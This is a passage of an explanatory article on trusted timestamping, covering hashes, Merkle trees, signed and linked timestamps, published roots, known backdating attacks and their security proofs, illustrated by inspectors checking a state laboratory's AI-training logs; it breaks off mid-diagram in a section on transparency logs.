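# Trusted timestamping and distributed witnessing against backdated digital records

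## What a timestamp proves and who might fake one

Trusted timestamping is a set of methods for showing that a digital record existed by a certain date. The record-keeper sends a short fingerprint of the record to an outside party on that date, and anyone who later doubts the date can check the record against the fingerprint. Cryptographers published the first practical schemes in the early 1990s, with patents and business papers in mind. Researchers now propose similar methods for checking agreements between states about artificial intelligence.

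Suppose that in March 2027 a state-backed laboratory starts training a large AI model. Every evening its engineers log the data they used, the code and settings they ran, and the intermediate versions of the model they saved. Three years later, under an agreement between two governments, foreign inspectors ask for the logs. The laboratory hands over 1,096 files, one for each day.

A file's date is weak evidence of when it was made, because a computer's owner can set the clock to any day and save a file under that date. The file's contents can also be changed without leaving any sign on the disk. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, contrasted this with a scientist's notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to tamper with unnoticed.

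Something close to the laboratory's case has already happened. In January 2019, investigators from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) copied the database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. WADA's compliance committee said that somebody had deleted or altered records in the preceding weeks, then back-dated computer systems and files to make the data seem untouched since 2015 (Infobae, *WADA Compliance Review Committee recommends series of strong consequences for RUSADA non-compliance*, 2021). But a whistleblower had already given WADA an older copy in October 2017, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2024/A/10388*, and the two copies did not match. Timestamping aims to give a verifier some of the same advantage without a whistleblower or an older copy of the records.

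### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) requires that such a function *h* be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find two different files *x* and *x′* with *h(x) = h(x′)*. Such pairs, called collisions, exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for a sound function. So nobody can pick a hash first and write a matching document afterwards or, in the paper's words, "a hash value must follow its associated document in time."

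If the laboratory gives the inspectors' government a hash of tonight's log, it commits to that log without revealing it and can no longer swap it for another. The laboratory must also keep the log, because the hash proves nothing without it.

Sending a separate hash for every file soon becomes tedious. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines many hashes into one. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that takes a left number *a* and a right number *b* and keeps the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b* + 11. Suppose the logs from Monday to Thursday have the toy hashes 17, 42, 58 and 93.

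```
                 31  (root)
               /            \
            56                36
           /  \              /  \
         17    42          58    93
        Mon    Tue         Wed   Thu
```

Monday and Tuesday give 3×17 + 7×42 + 11 = 356, and keeping the last two digits leaves 56. Wednesday and Thursday give 3×58 + 7×93 + 11 = 836, which leaves 36. Combining those two results gives 3×56 + 7×36 + 11 = 431, so the root is 31, and the laboratory publishes only that number.

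In 2030 the inspectors ask for Wednesday's log. The laboratory hands it over with a proof that lists 93 on the right, then 56 on the left. The inspectors hash the log themselves and get 58. They combine 58 with 93 to get 36, then combine 56 with 36 to get 31, which matches the published root. They do this without seeing the other three logs. If somebody had edited Wednesday's log so that it hashed to 59, the same steps would have given 39 and then 52, which doesn't match the root.

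The toy function is too weak for real use, because about one edited log in a hundred would hash to 58 by chance. For a 256-bit hash, the chance is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>. The proofs also stay short as records accumulate, because a proof for one of *N* records needs only log<sub>2</sub> *N* hashes, rounded up. Any one of the laboratory's 1,096 logs needs eleven.

A digital signature ties a record to a person or organisation. The signer computes it from the record's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes forging a signature without the secret key as intractable. A certificate authority signs a certificate that links the public key to a name. None of this proves when the record was signed. If a thief copies the key, nobody can tell from a signature alone whether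 the owner made it before the theft or the thief made it afterwards.

### The before and after bounds

Bayer and colleagues reason from causality that an event's place in history is secure if earlier events helped to determine it and later events depend on it. For a document, these links give an earliest and a latest possible date.

To show that a log existed *before* some date, the laboratory has to cause an event that depends on the log and that other people can observe, such as publishing the root of the tree. To show that the log was finished *after* some date, the laboratory has to include something in it that nobody could have predicted, such as share prices or lottery numbers. If the log for Wednesday, 3 March 2027 includes Tuesday's closing prices in New York, and the laboratory publishes the root on Thursday evening, then the log was finished between Tuesday's close and Thursday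 evening.

Only the publication helps against backdating, because in 2030 anyone can look up the share prices of March 2027 and copy them into a new log. The prices prove that the file was not finished before that date, but inspectors seldom worry that a file is older than claimed. Even then, the prices date only the finished file and not the work it describes, since the engineers could paste Tuesday's prices into text they wrote in January. Haber and Stornetta therefore advise treating a timestamp in general only as evidence against backdating. They make an exception where the stamping is part of creating the record, as when a telephone switch cannot process a call without data from the previous call.

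### An authority that signs the time

The easiest way to get an external date for a document is to request one from a service. Haber and Stornetta begin with a "digital safety-deposit box": the client sends in a document, and the service records the date and keeps a copy. This exposes the document, takes up storage and fails if the service loses the copy. Sending only a hash avoids the exposure and most of the storage. If the service then adds the time, signs the hash and time together and returns the result, it doesn't need to keep anything.

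*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, turned this idea into an internet standard. The laboratory's computer sends the hash and the name of the hash function, and may add a large random number to recognise a fresh reply. The timestamping authority checks only that the hash has the right length. It adds a serial number and the time, signs everything with a key reserved for this purpose, and sends back the signed token. In 2030 the inspectors would hash the log, compare the result with the hash in the token, and check the signature and the authority's certificate.

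Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a "qualified" timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data it covers are intact, so a party that disputes the date has to rebut that presumption. A national supervisory body grants qualified status, auditors check providers at least every two years, and each member state publishes a list of the providers it trusts. A provider that follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) keeps its signing keys in certified secure devices and accepts requests over an encrypted web connection using RFC 3161, the 2001 standard that remains central to European practice.

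Even a genuine timestamp can become unreliable as the cryptography behind it weakens. Bayer and colleagues cited the hash function MD4 as apparently sound in 1992, and cryptographers found collisions in it within a few years. They proposed that, before the old method fails, the owner use a newer method to timestamp the document together with its old certificate. The 1991 paper had suggested renewing the certificate alone. That was a mistake, because someone who can find collisions in the old hash function could put a different document under the same certificate.

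Renewing a timestamp doesn't protect against a dishonest authority. *MoPS (2017)*, a design for long-term storage, identifies the drawback of signed timestamps as the need for users to trust the authority to enter the correct time. In 2030, for example, the key-holder could write a log, hash it, enter 3 March 2027 as the time, and sign. The token would pass every check that a genuine one would, because nothing in it depends on an event that outsiders could have observed in 2027.

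Anyone who steals an authority's keys can also forge pre-dated timestamps on any document, as Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. Adams and colleagues say that after such a theft nobody can trust any token signed with that key. They suggest telling real tokens from false ones by using an audit trail of everything the authority has issued, or a token for the same record from another authority.

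Certified devices make theft harder, but they offer little protection if the operator is dishonest or a government orders it to sign. The laboratory's timestamping authority may well be in the same country, hold its licence from the same government and keep its audit trail on servers there. European law treats such foreign services as equivalent to qualified European ones only under an international agreement or a specific legal act. The technical remedies prevent any single key-holder from choosing the date. Haber and Stornetta proposed chaining each timestamp to earlier ones, and Syta and colleagues proposed requiring countersignatures from many independent witnesses.

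### Five kinds of dishonesty

Backdating is only one thing the laboratory might do. The table assumes the laboratory sent hashes to an honest outside party from the first day.

| Act | What the laboratory does | What the 2027 timestamps show |
|---|---|---|
| Backdate | Writes a log in 2030 and dates it March 2027 | No matching hash from 2027 exists |
| Alter | Edits a genuine 2027 log in 2030 | The log no longer matches its hash |
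| Omit | Runs extra training and never logs it, or withholds a log | Nothing, unless the missing log left a hash or a gap |
| Record falsehoods at the time | Enters half the computing power it really used | A genuine date on a false log |
| Prepare parallel histories | Commits to two conflicting logs for the same day and later reveals one | A genuine date on whichever log it reveals |

A timestamp directly addresses only backdating and alteration. A log without a 2027 hash may still be genuine, so inspectors can stop backdating only by refusing every log that lacks one. A mismatched hash exposes an alteration but cannot restore the original text. WADA's older copy of the Moscow database was more useful because it contained the missing entries.

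Timestamping helps detect only some omissions. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash each day's documents, list the hashes in a daily log and timestamp the log. An auditor can then notice that a listed document is missing, but cannot use the log to detect a document that was never listed.

The timestamps are genuine in both falsehoods and parallel histories. Peter Todd, who developed the timestamping service OpenTimestamps, discussed a colleague who denies having said something in an online chat a year earlier. A timestamped chat log may not settle the dispute, because somebody who had foreseen it could have timestamped two conflicting logs and kept both.

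This takes almost no effort. Suppose the laboratory expects ten yes-or-no questions from future inspectors. The answers can combine in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways, and a single Merkle tree can hold a version of the log for each. Proving that any one version is in the tree takes ten hashes, and the published root looks the same as any other. To prevent this scheme, the inspectors would have to settle in advance how many records a tree may hold, which position belongs to which day, and where the laboratory must publish the root.

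How much this matters depends on what the record-keeper could foresee. Haber and Stornetta call a document "tamper-unpredictable" if the motive or the knowledge needed to falsify it appears only long after its creation. A company's ordinary letters are tamper-unpredictable, since nobody knows which will prove embarrassing, and routine timestamping protects them well. The laboratory's logs may not be, because if its managers expect inspections from the start, they have a reason to falsify the logs on the day they write them.

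### The state as adversary

A dishonest laboratory acting alone would need an accomplice at the timestamping authority to backdate a record, but a state can order the authority to do it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking AI agreements between rival countries, builds its threat model on this case. The prover, whose records are in question, is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies." The verifier, which checks those records, is a pact of the same kind and wants to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. In this model, both have the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world.

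Under this definition, the laboratory, the domestic timestamping and certificate authorities, the internet providers and the national newspapers count as one party, so tokens from two domestic authorities are no stronger evidence than a token from one. The verifier can keep its own clocks and archives, and the simplest anchor would be a hash in the inspectors' own files. But such a verifier may also lie. It could lose an inconvenient hash or deny receiving it, so the laboratory also has reason to want a signed receipt or an anchor that neither government controls. Hashes also appeal here because of the fear of theft. Under the draft's design, the prover hands over only signed hashes, keeps the records at home, and later opens a random sample of them in a secure facility.

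The draft also assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. It takes this "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating is not worthwhile for such a state if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If inspectors would catch a forged log one time in five, forging it is worthwhile only when the gain is more than a fifth of the harm from exposure.

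The calculation weakens if a state can explain away a failed check. A faulty memory chip may cause a hash mismatch, and under the draft, both sides would agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) records that, in the Moscow affair, RUSADA denied that anyone had manipulated the data and argued that, if someone had, it was not responsible. The arbitrators found that manipulation had taken place and, as the broadcaster CJME reported, blamed the Russian authorities. Their ruling came almost two years after WADA copied the database.

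## Linked timestamps and hashes printed in newspapers

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed two ways to guard against an authority that signs false dates. In the first, each timestamp includes a hash that covers the timestamps before it. In the second, a client must get dated signatures from several other clients that it cannot choose. A year later, they and Dave Bayer proposed combining many requests into a tree and printing its root in a newspaper. Later work showed that the linked scheme is insecure without this kind of publication.

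### The linked chain

Suppose that on 3 March 2027 the laboratory is client number 500 of a timestamping service. A bank was number 499 and a hospital will be number 501. The exchange goes as follows, in the notation of Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*.

1. The laboratory sends its name, ID<sub>500</sub>, and the hash of its log, *y*<sub>500</sub>.
2. The service signs the certificate *C*<sub>500</sub> = (500, *t*<sub>500</sub>, ID<sub>500</sub>, *y*<sub>500</sub>, *L*<sub>500</sub>). Here *t*<sub>500</sub> is the time, and *L*<sub>500</sub> = (*t*<sub>499</sub>, ID<sub>499</sub>, *y*<sub>499</sub>, *H*(*L*<sub>499</sub>)) is the link to the bank's request.
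3. When the hospital's request comes in, the service sends the laboratory its signed certificate and the hospital's name.

The link in the laboratory's certificate repeats the bank's time, name and hash. It also contains a hash of the bank's link, which covers number 498, and so on back to the first client. An inspector who doubts the laboratory's date can ask the hospital for certificate 501 and check that it contains the laboratory's hash and *H*(*L*<sub>500</sub>). The inspector can then check number 502, or go back to the bank. If the service later inserted a request between the bank and the laboratory, the laboratory's certificate would still list the bank as its predecessor. Changing anything further back would alter hashes that later clients already hold, unless the service could find a collision in *H*.

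Clients keep the certificates, so the service needs no archive, but the chain breaks when a client loses its certificates or closes down. In a variant, each certificate links to the last *k* requests, so an inspector can ask any of *k* neighbours.

Haber and Stornetta, quoted by Just, admit that one way to cheat is to invent a whole chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger that one anticipates." A private service would need many accomplices to do this, but a state could fill the chain with its own ministries, banks and hospitals.

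### Signers the client cannot choose

Instead of a chain, the second scheme uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting value into a long sequence that looks random. The generator takes the hash of the log as its starting value and picks several names from the list of clients. Each of those clients dates and signs the hash. Anyone can rerun the generator to check that the right clients signed. Bayer and colleagues see an advantage in this scheme because the signatures themselves record the witnessing and the date doesn't depend on clients keeping old files.

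The protection depends on what fraction of clients are corrupt. If one in ten is corrupt and the scheme asks for ten signatures, the chance that all ten signers drawn for a given log are corrupt is one in 10<sup>10</sup>. But a forger can add a space to the log and draw again, and a computer can make ten billion draws quickly. With 25 signatures, the forger would need about 10<sup>25</sup> draws, which very few organisations could carry out. If half the clients are corrupt, about 34 million draws are enough even with 25 signatures, and if the laboratory's government controls every client, the first draw succeeds.

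### The tree and the printed root

An inspector following a linked chain can stop at the first certificate that is already trustworthy. If there is only one such certificate in every million, this may take a million steps. Bayer and colleagues cut the number to twenty by combining the million hashes in a Merkle tree and publicising the root. They compared the tree to a world championship. Local networks combine their requests and send the result to a regional tree, and the regional results are combined in a global tree that no single company has to run.

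They suggested printing the global root at least once a day in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. In 2030 the inspectors recompute the root from the log and its twenty hashes and compare it with a library's copy of the newspaper. They don't need a signature, the service's files or help from other clients.

A service can also link the roots by hashing each new root together with the previous day's value. This example uses the earlier toy function, which keeps the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b* + 11, and starts with a value of 50 from Sunday.

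| Day | Root of the day's tree | Linked value | Linked value after a forgery on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 31 | 78 | 78 |
| Tuesday | 64 (forged: 65) | 93 | 00 |
| Wednesday | 20 | 30 | 51 |
| Thursday | 77 | 40 | 03 |

Monday's linked value is 78, the last two digits of 3×50 + 7×31 + 11 = 378. Suppose the newspaper prints only Thursday's value, 40. A year later, somebody adds a forged request to Tuesday's tree, changing its root from 64 to 65. This changes each later linked value, so Thursday's becomes 03, which doesn't match the 40 in the newspaper.

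With a real hash function, the forger would have to find different inputs that lead to the printed value, or replace every surviving copy of the newspaper. A government might replace the copies in its own libraries, but one original copy in a foreign library or in the inspectors' files would expose the switch.

If on Thursday a newspaper prints a hash covering Monday's log, the hash proves only that the log existed by Thursday. Readers still have to trust the service's claim that the log existed on Monday, unless other people recorded the service's daily broadcasts.

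Bayer and colleagues still saw uses for the older schemes alongside the tree. A linked chain shows the exact order of entries, which matters in a laboratory notebook and would matter for a series of saved models, each built from the last. A tree also doesn't guarantee a minimum number of witnesses. The researchers imagined a company linking its own records and sending the final value to a shared service. That service would build the trees, and randomly chosen clients would sign each root.

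### Backdating with one accomplice

The 1991 scheme was supposed to work even if clients didn't trust the service. Mike Just, then at Carleton University, found that a dishonest service and a single client could backdate a document without finding a hash collision or building a long fake chain.

Each certificate links backwards, so it fixes what came before it, but the service can still attach two different successors to it. Suppose the laboratory has been sending in meaningless files at regular intervals, and request 500 was one of them. In 2030 the laboratory writes a new log. The service forks the chain by giving the log a second certificate numbered 500, dated a minute after the bank's and linked to the bank's request.

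```
                   +-- 500 laboratory (dummy, 2027) --- 501 hospital --- ...
... --- 499 bank --+
                   +-- 500 laboratory (forged, 2030) -- 501 new client -- ...
```

An inspector who traces the chain backwards from the forged certificate reaches the bank, whose records correctly list the laboratory as the next client. Tracing forwards, the inspector finds clients who joined the lower branch in good faith. Without the dummy request, the service would have needed the bank as a second accomplice. Linking each certificate to *k* earlier ones doesn't stop the attack, because the laboratory can send *k* dummy requests in a row.

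The fork leaves traces. Two certificates have the number 500, though an inspector would notice only by comparing certificates from both branches. An inspector could also take certificates from random clients and try to trace a path between them, which fails if they lie on different branches. The lower branch also jumps from 2027 to 2030 in a single step. Such a gap would be hard to interpret, Just thought, because the scheme has no rule about how long a gap may be. A three-year jump would surely arouse suspicion, so the simple attack suits backdating by hours or days. To cover three years, the service would have to fill the gap with invented certificates, which again is easier for a state. Even if inspectors find the fork, the service can claim that a thief stole its key, and a judge may have no way to tell which branch is genuine.

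Regular publication prevents most of this backdating. If a newspaper prints the latest link every Sunday, inspectors accept a log as belonging to the week of 3 March 2027 only if a chain of hashes leads from it to the value printed on 7 March. A log written in 2030 could not have affected that value. Inspectors also don't need to question the neighbours in the chain. The service can still fork the chain between printings, so it can backdate a log by up to a week if the newspaper prints weekly, or up to a day if it prints daily. Mike Just objected to calling publication an extra layer of security, because he had shown the scheme to be insecure without it.

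A scheme by the cryptographers Benaloh and de Mare has a related gap, which Just identified. Its users start from a number based on the date and raise it in turn to the power of each document's hash. The date goes into the calculation, but a checker cannot recover it from the result. Just's remedy was to store the result and the date together in a place that nobody can tamper with, so here too the checker gets the date from the publication.

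### What the proofs establish

Cryptographers long assumed that hash-based timestamps are secure as long as nobody can find collisions. In 2004, Buldas and Saarepera pointed out in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes* that nobody had published a rigorous proof of this. They also found that no scheme could meet the existing definition of security.

Under that definition, a forger wins by producing a valid certificate for a hash that was never sent to the service. The forger can do this easily by picking two random values *x* and *z*, sending in *h*(*x*, *z*), and adding *z* to the front of the list of hashes in the returned certificate. The result is a valid certificate for *x*, which was never sent to the service. This isn't backdating, because *x* existed before the request. The laboratory does the same thing honestly whenever it builds its own tree and sends in only the root.

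The old definition ignored precomputation, the work that a forger can do before publishing anything. Buldas and Saarepera replaced it with one based on a patent thief called Bob, who colludes with the service. Bob first publishes any values he likes, which needn't come from a proper tree. Then Alice describes an invention that Bob could not have predicted. Bob edits her text slightly and looks for a chain of hashes from his version to one of his published values. The scheme is secure if his chance of finding one is negligible.

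They proved that it is, provided that nobody can find collisions in the hash function and checkers accept only a limited set of chain shapes, meaning the sequences of left and right turns on the way up to the root. If Bob's method succeeded fairly often, running it on two different new documents would sometimes produce chains that reach the same published value by the same turns, because there are few published values and few shapes. The two chains would start from different hashes and end at the same one, so at some step two different inputs would give the same output, which is a collision and contradicts the first condition.

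Without the limit on shapes, collision resistance isn't enough. Buldas and Laanoja, in *Security Proofs for Hash Tree Time-Stamping* (2013), showed how to alter any collision-resistant function so that about half of all possible hash values lie on ready-made paths to one known root. The altered function is still collision-resistant, but a forger who publishes that root can later connect about half of all new documents to it. Nobody would choose such a function, and SHA-256 has no known structure of this kind. Still, inspectors who want a proof based on collision resistance must check the shapes too. According to Buldas and Saarepera, no timestamping scheme in use in 2004 did so. The check takes little computation if the inspectors fix the depth of the laboratory's trees in advance, which they would want to do anyway to stop the laboratory from committing parallel histories.

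Even with the limit, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Buldas and Laanoja measure an attack by its time-success ratio, which is its running time divided by its probability of success. An attack that takes 2<sup>60</sup> steps and works one time in four has a ratio of 2<sup>62</sup>. Let *r* be the ratio of a backdater, and let *C* be the size of the tree or, more exactly, the number of shapes that checkers accept. The tightest proof from collision resistance turns this backdater into a collision-finder with a ratio of about

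14 × √*C* × *r*<sup>1.5</sup>.

Anyone can find a collision in a 256-bit hash in about 2<sup>128</sup> steps by hashing files until two of them match, so a proof can assume at most that nobody does better. For trees of 2<sup>32</sup> records, or about four billion, √*C* is 2<sup>16</sup> and 14 is about 2<sup>3.8</sup>, so 2<sup>19.8</sup> × *r*<sup>1.5</sup> must be at least 2<sup>128</sup>. Then *r*<sup>1.5</sup> is at least 2<sup>108.2</sup>, and *r* is at least about 2<sup>72</sup>.

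A state could afford 2<sup>72</sup> steps. To guarantee 2<sup>80</sup>, which Buldas and Laanoja call the standard for commercial security, the trees would have to hold fewer than a thousand records. This is a limit of the proof, and nobody knows an attack that backdates a SHA-256 timestamp in anything like 2<sup>72</sup> steps. No proof from collision resistance alone can do much better, so Buldas and Laanoja tried stronger assumptions. For the same hash length and tree size, their formulas give these results:

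| Assumption about the hash function | Lowest ratio for a backdater |
|---|---|
| Nobody can find collisions faster than by brute force | about 2<sup>72</sup> |
| Pre-image awareness | about 2<sup>95</sup> |
| Strong pre-image awareness | about 2<sup>121</sup> |
| It behaves like a random function | 2<sup>127.5</sup> |

Pre-image awareness means, roughly, that anyone who publishes a hash and later reveals a matching file must have known the file when they published the hash. The strong version is a technical refinement. In the last row, the size of the tree makes no difference. *Bounded Pre-image Awareness and the Security of Hash-Tree Keyless Signatures* (Buldas, Laanoja and colleagues, 2014) later gave a tighter proof for trees without a size limit, again assuming a property related to pre-image awareness.

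The reliability of the last row depends on how closely SHA-256 resembles a random function. SHA-256 differs from a random function in at least one way that matters for timestamps.

### Publishing the hash before the document

SHA-256 splits a file into 64-byte blocks and uses each block in turn to update a 256-bit internal state. The final state is the hash. Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 work the same way. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) describes an attack that uses this design to publish a hash first and make a matching document later. In the paper's example, a self-styled Nostradamus prints an MD5 hash in the *New York Times* in early 2006. A few weeks after the year ends, he reveals a message that has this hash and begins with the closing prices of 500 shares on the last business day of 2006.

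For a hash of *n* bits, the forger proceeds like this:

1. Start from 2<sup>*k*</sup> different internal states and search for blocks that bring pairs of them together. This leaves half as many states. Repeat until only one is left. The finished structure, called a diamond, costs about 2<sup>*n*/2 + *k*/2 + 2</sup> steps.
2. Publish the final hash.
3. When the facts are known, write the document. Try out extra blocks at the end of it until one leads to any of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> starting states, which takes about 2<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> tries.
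4. Follow the diamond from that state to its end and append the blocks along the way. The whole file now has the published hash.

A wider diamond takes more work to build but shortens the later search. The total work is lowest when the two stages take about the same number of steps, which Kelsey and Kohno put at *k* = (*n* − 5)/3. For a 128-bit hash, *k* is 41 and the attack takes about 2<sup>87</sup> steps. For a 256-bit hash, *k* is 251/3, or about 84. Building the diamond then takes 2<sup>128 + 42 + 2</sup> = 2<sup>172</sup> steps, and the search takes 2<sup>256 − 84</sup>, which is also 2<sup>172</sup>. Against a random function, the forger would need about 2<sup>256</sup> steps.

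Kelsey and Kohno describe a thief who sends hashes to a timestamping service at regular intervals and later writes a description of somebody else's invention that matches one of the old hashes. The laboratory could try the same with a training log. The extra blocks needed to produce the match would be easy to hide, since for a 256-bit hash they total less than 6 kilobytes and can contain sensible text with small variations. In a file of model weights, even random bytes might go unnoticed.

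At 2<sup>172</sup> steps, though, the attack is far beyond any state, unless it secretly has a much faster way to find collisions in SHA-256. A 128-bit hash is riskier, because a government might conceivably build machines for a calculation of 2<sup>87</sup> steps, and some versions of the attack take fewer steps. If the forger can list the likely openings of the document in advance, they can build the diamond from those openings and skip the second search. If the document is a list of yes-or-no answers, the forger needs only one collision per answer, and for MD5 can use the fast methods that cryptographers have published. With SHA-256, each answer would still take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

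### How signatures and printed hashes age

Once a signature scheme fails and people can work out an authority's private key from its public key, they can backdate tokens as if they had stolen the private key. A printed root involves no key, so breaking the signature scheme would not help a forger in 2045 connect a new document to a number that has been in library copies since 2027.

Many signed timestamps use RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. In September 2026, Weis used the AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number, and he gives the two factors in *RSA-896* (2026). It was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one graphics processor running for 30 years), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele,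 2026).

The keys now in common use have 2,048 bits. A monitoring site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard and credits the 2026 records to faster engineering. It also reports that the US standards agency NIST will deprecate RSA-2048 in 2030 and disallow it in 2035. A token that the laboratory obtains in 2027 could easily be needed after the scheme used to sign it has been retired.

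Printed roots become less reliable when their hash functions fail, but this usually happens in stages, beginning with a collision attack, in which the attacker creates two files with the same hash. Forging a record under an old root is much harder, because the forger needs a second file that matches a hash already in print. When Kelsey and Kohno wrote in 2006, there were collision attacks on MD5, but nobody knew how to find a file for a given MD5 hash. So if cryptographers publish a collision attack on SHA-256 in 2045, honest timestamps from 2027 won't immediately become worthless. But a laboratory that already knew of the attack in 2027 could have prepared two files with the same hash. A state's cryptographers may know of attacks before the public does, so inspectors would be wise to change hash functions well before the first published collision.

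The laboratory can keep its 2027 date by re-stamping the log before SHA-256 fails. Suppose cryptographers begin to doubt SHA-256 in 2040. The laboratory then uses a newer function to hash its 2027 log and certificate together, and has the result printed in a newspaper. If SHA-256 fails in 2045, the 2040 newspaper proves that the certificate existed when nobody could have forged it, so the 2027 date remains valid. Bayer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to signatures. If a signed document has a timestamp from before a thief stole the key, the signature remains valid, even though nobody should trust later signatures made with that key.

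The new hash must cover the log itself, so the laboratory has to reread its whole archive. The inspectors cannot do this for it, because they hold only hashes. A laboratory with something to hide could deliberately skip re-stamping and call it an oversight, so an agreement would have to set dates for re-stamping and make missing one a violation. Standards already exist for such long-term schemes. Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017), in *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions*, argued that these schemes need formal security analysis to reduce the risk of a design error.

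### SHA-256 and the AI results of 2026

SHA-256 mixes each block in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record for a collision attack stood at 31 steps for over a decade. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* used that attack to produce an actual pair of colliding messages. In early 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues extended the theoretical record to 37 steps in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made collisions practical for 35 steps in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*.

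The furthest attack on SHA-256 so far covers 38 of its 64 steps, leaving a margin of 26. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, estimate its complexity at 2<sup>104.3</sup>, against 2<sup>58.1</sup> for 36 steps, so two more steps require about 2<sup>46</sup> times as much computation. Their method reaches 39 steps for the related function SHA-512, but not for SHA-256. All of these are collision attacks, and a forger working against an old printed root would need a stronger kind of attack.

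AI systems also found new attacks in 2026, though none on SHA-256. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other is on a shortened version of the cipher AES. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the HAWK attack recovers the key of a small test version in under four hours on one server. The AES attack covers seven of ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data. The HAWK result matters for signed timestamps because schemes of this kind are supposed to replace RSA.

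Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, is confident that language models won't break established hash functions. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) argues that most public-key schemes have a mathematical structure that an attacker can exploit, as Claude exploited a hidden symmetry in HAWK. Designers of hash functions try to leave no such structure. BLAKE3 is a long run of simple bit operations and additions, and researchers have already spent thousands of hours looking for statistical patterns in functions like it. This is a good reason to doubt that SHA-256 will collapse suddenly, but less reason to expect no progress in attacking it. The record for SHA-256 moved by seven steps in the same year, largely through automated searches of a kind that AI systems can also set up and run.

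In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic published its own proof, *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Cryptographers can write a search for SHA-256 collisions as a problem of this type, and the groups behind the 2026 attacks already use solvers for such problems, but the new algorithm is faster only for enormous ones. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time for *n* variables as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), with an unknown constant in the exponent. For a collision search with 2<sup>17</sup>, or 131,072, variables and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 130,000 times that constant, whereas simply hashing files until two match takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Confidence in SHA-256 comes from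 decades of failed attacks and never depended on the hypothesis.

The AI result closest to hashing comes from *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026), in which AI agents found faults in eight published designs. One was a hash function inside a signature scheme, for which the agents produced two readable messages of equal length with the same hash. In all eight designs, the basic assumption held, and the fault lay in how the designers had built on it. One recurring cause was a format that runs pieces of data together without marking where each piece ends.

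Timestamping has failed before without a break in the hash function. An attack by Just forked the chain, and the security proof by Buldas and Saarepera needed an extra rule about the shapes of hash chains. Security proofs may also contain errors. Aumasson asked language models to check the proofs in papers from a leading 2026 cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them, though the results may still be true. For the laboratory's logs, a careless file format is a more likely weakness than a collision in SHA-256, and both governments could have AI systems check the format for mistakes before the first root is printed.

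## Public logs countersigned by independent witnesses

A newspaper prints a root once a day at most, and a dishonest service can still fork its chain between printings. A transparency log publishes signed roots far more often, along with proofs that entries have only been added to the list. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which is designed to expose certificate authorities that issue a website's certificate to the wrong person. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify version 2.0 of the protocol and note that the mechanism could log any kind of data. Today's certificate logs accept only certificates from approved authorities, so the laboratory would need a log with different admission rules.

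### From a submission to a checkpoint

Suppose the laboratory uses such a public log for its daily records.

1. The laboratory submits the hash of a record.
2. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include it, with the date and time of acceptance.
3. The operator adds the entry to a Merkle tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy allows one minute at most for logs of the newest type.
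4. The operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the time, the number of entries and the root.
5. Anyone can then ask for an inclusion proof, which leads from an entry to the root, or a consistency proof, which leads from an older checkpoint to a newer one.

The earlier toy function, which keeps the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b* + 11, can illustrate both proofs. Suppose the laboratory's records from Monday to Thursday are the log's first four entries, and three other clients then submit one entry each, with hashes 25, 70 and 64.

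```
                      13  (root)
                 /            \
             31                  87
           /    \              /    \
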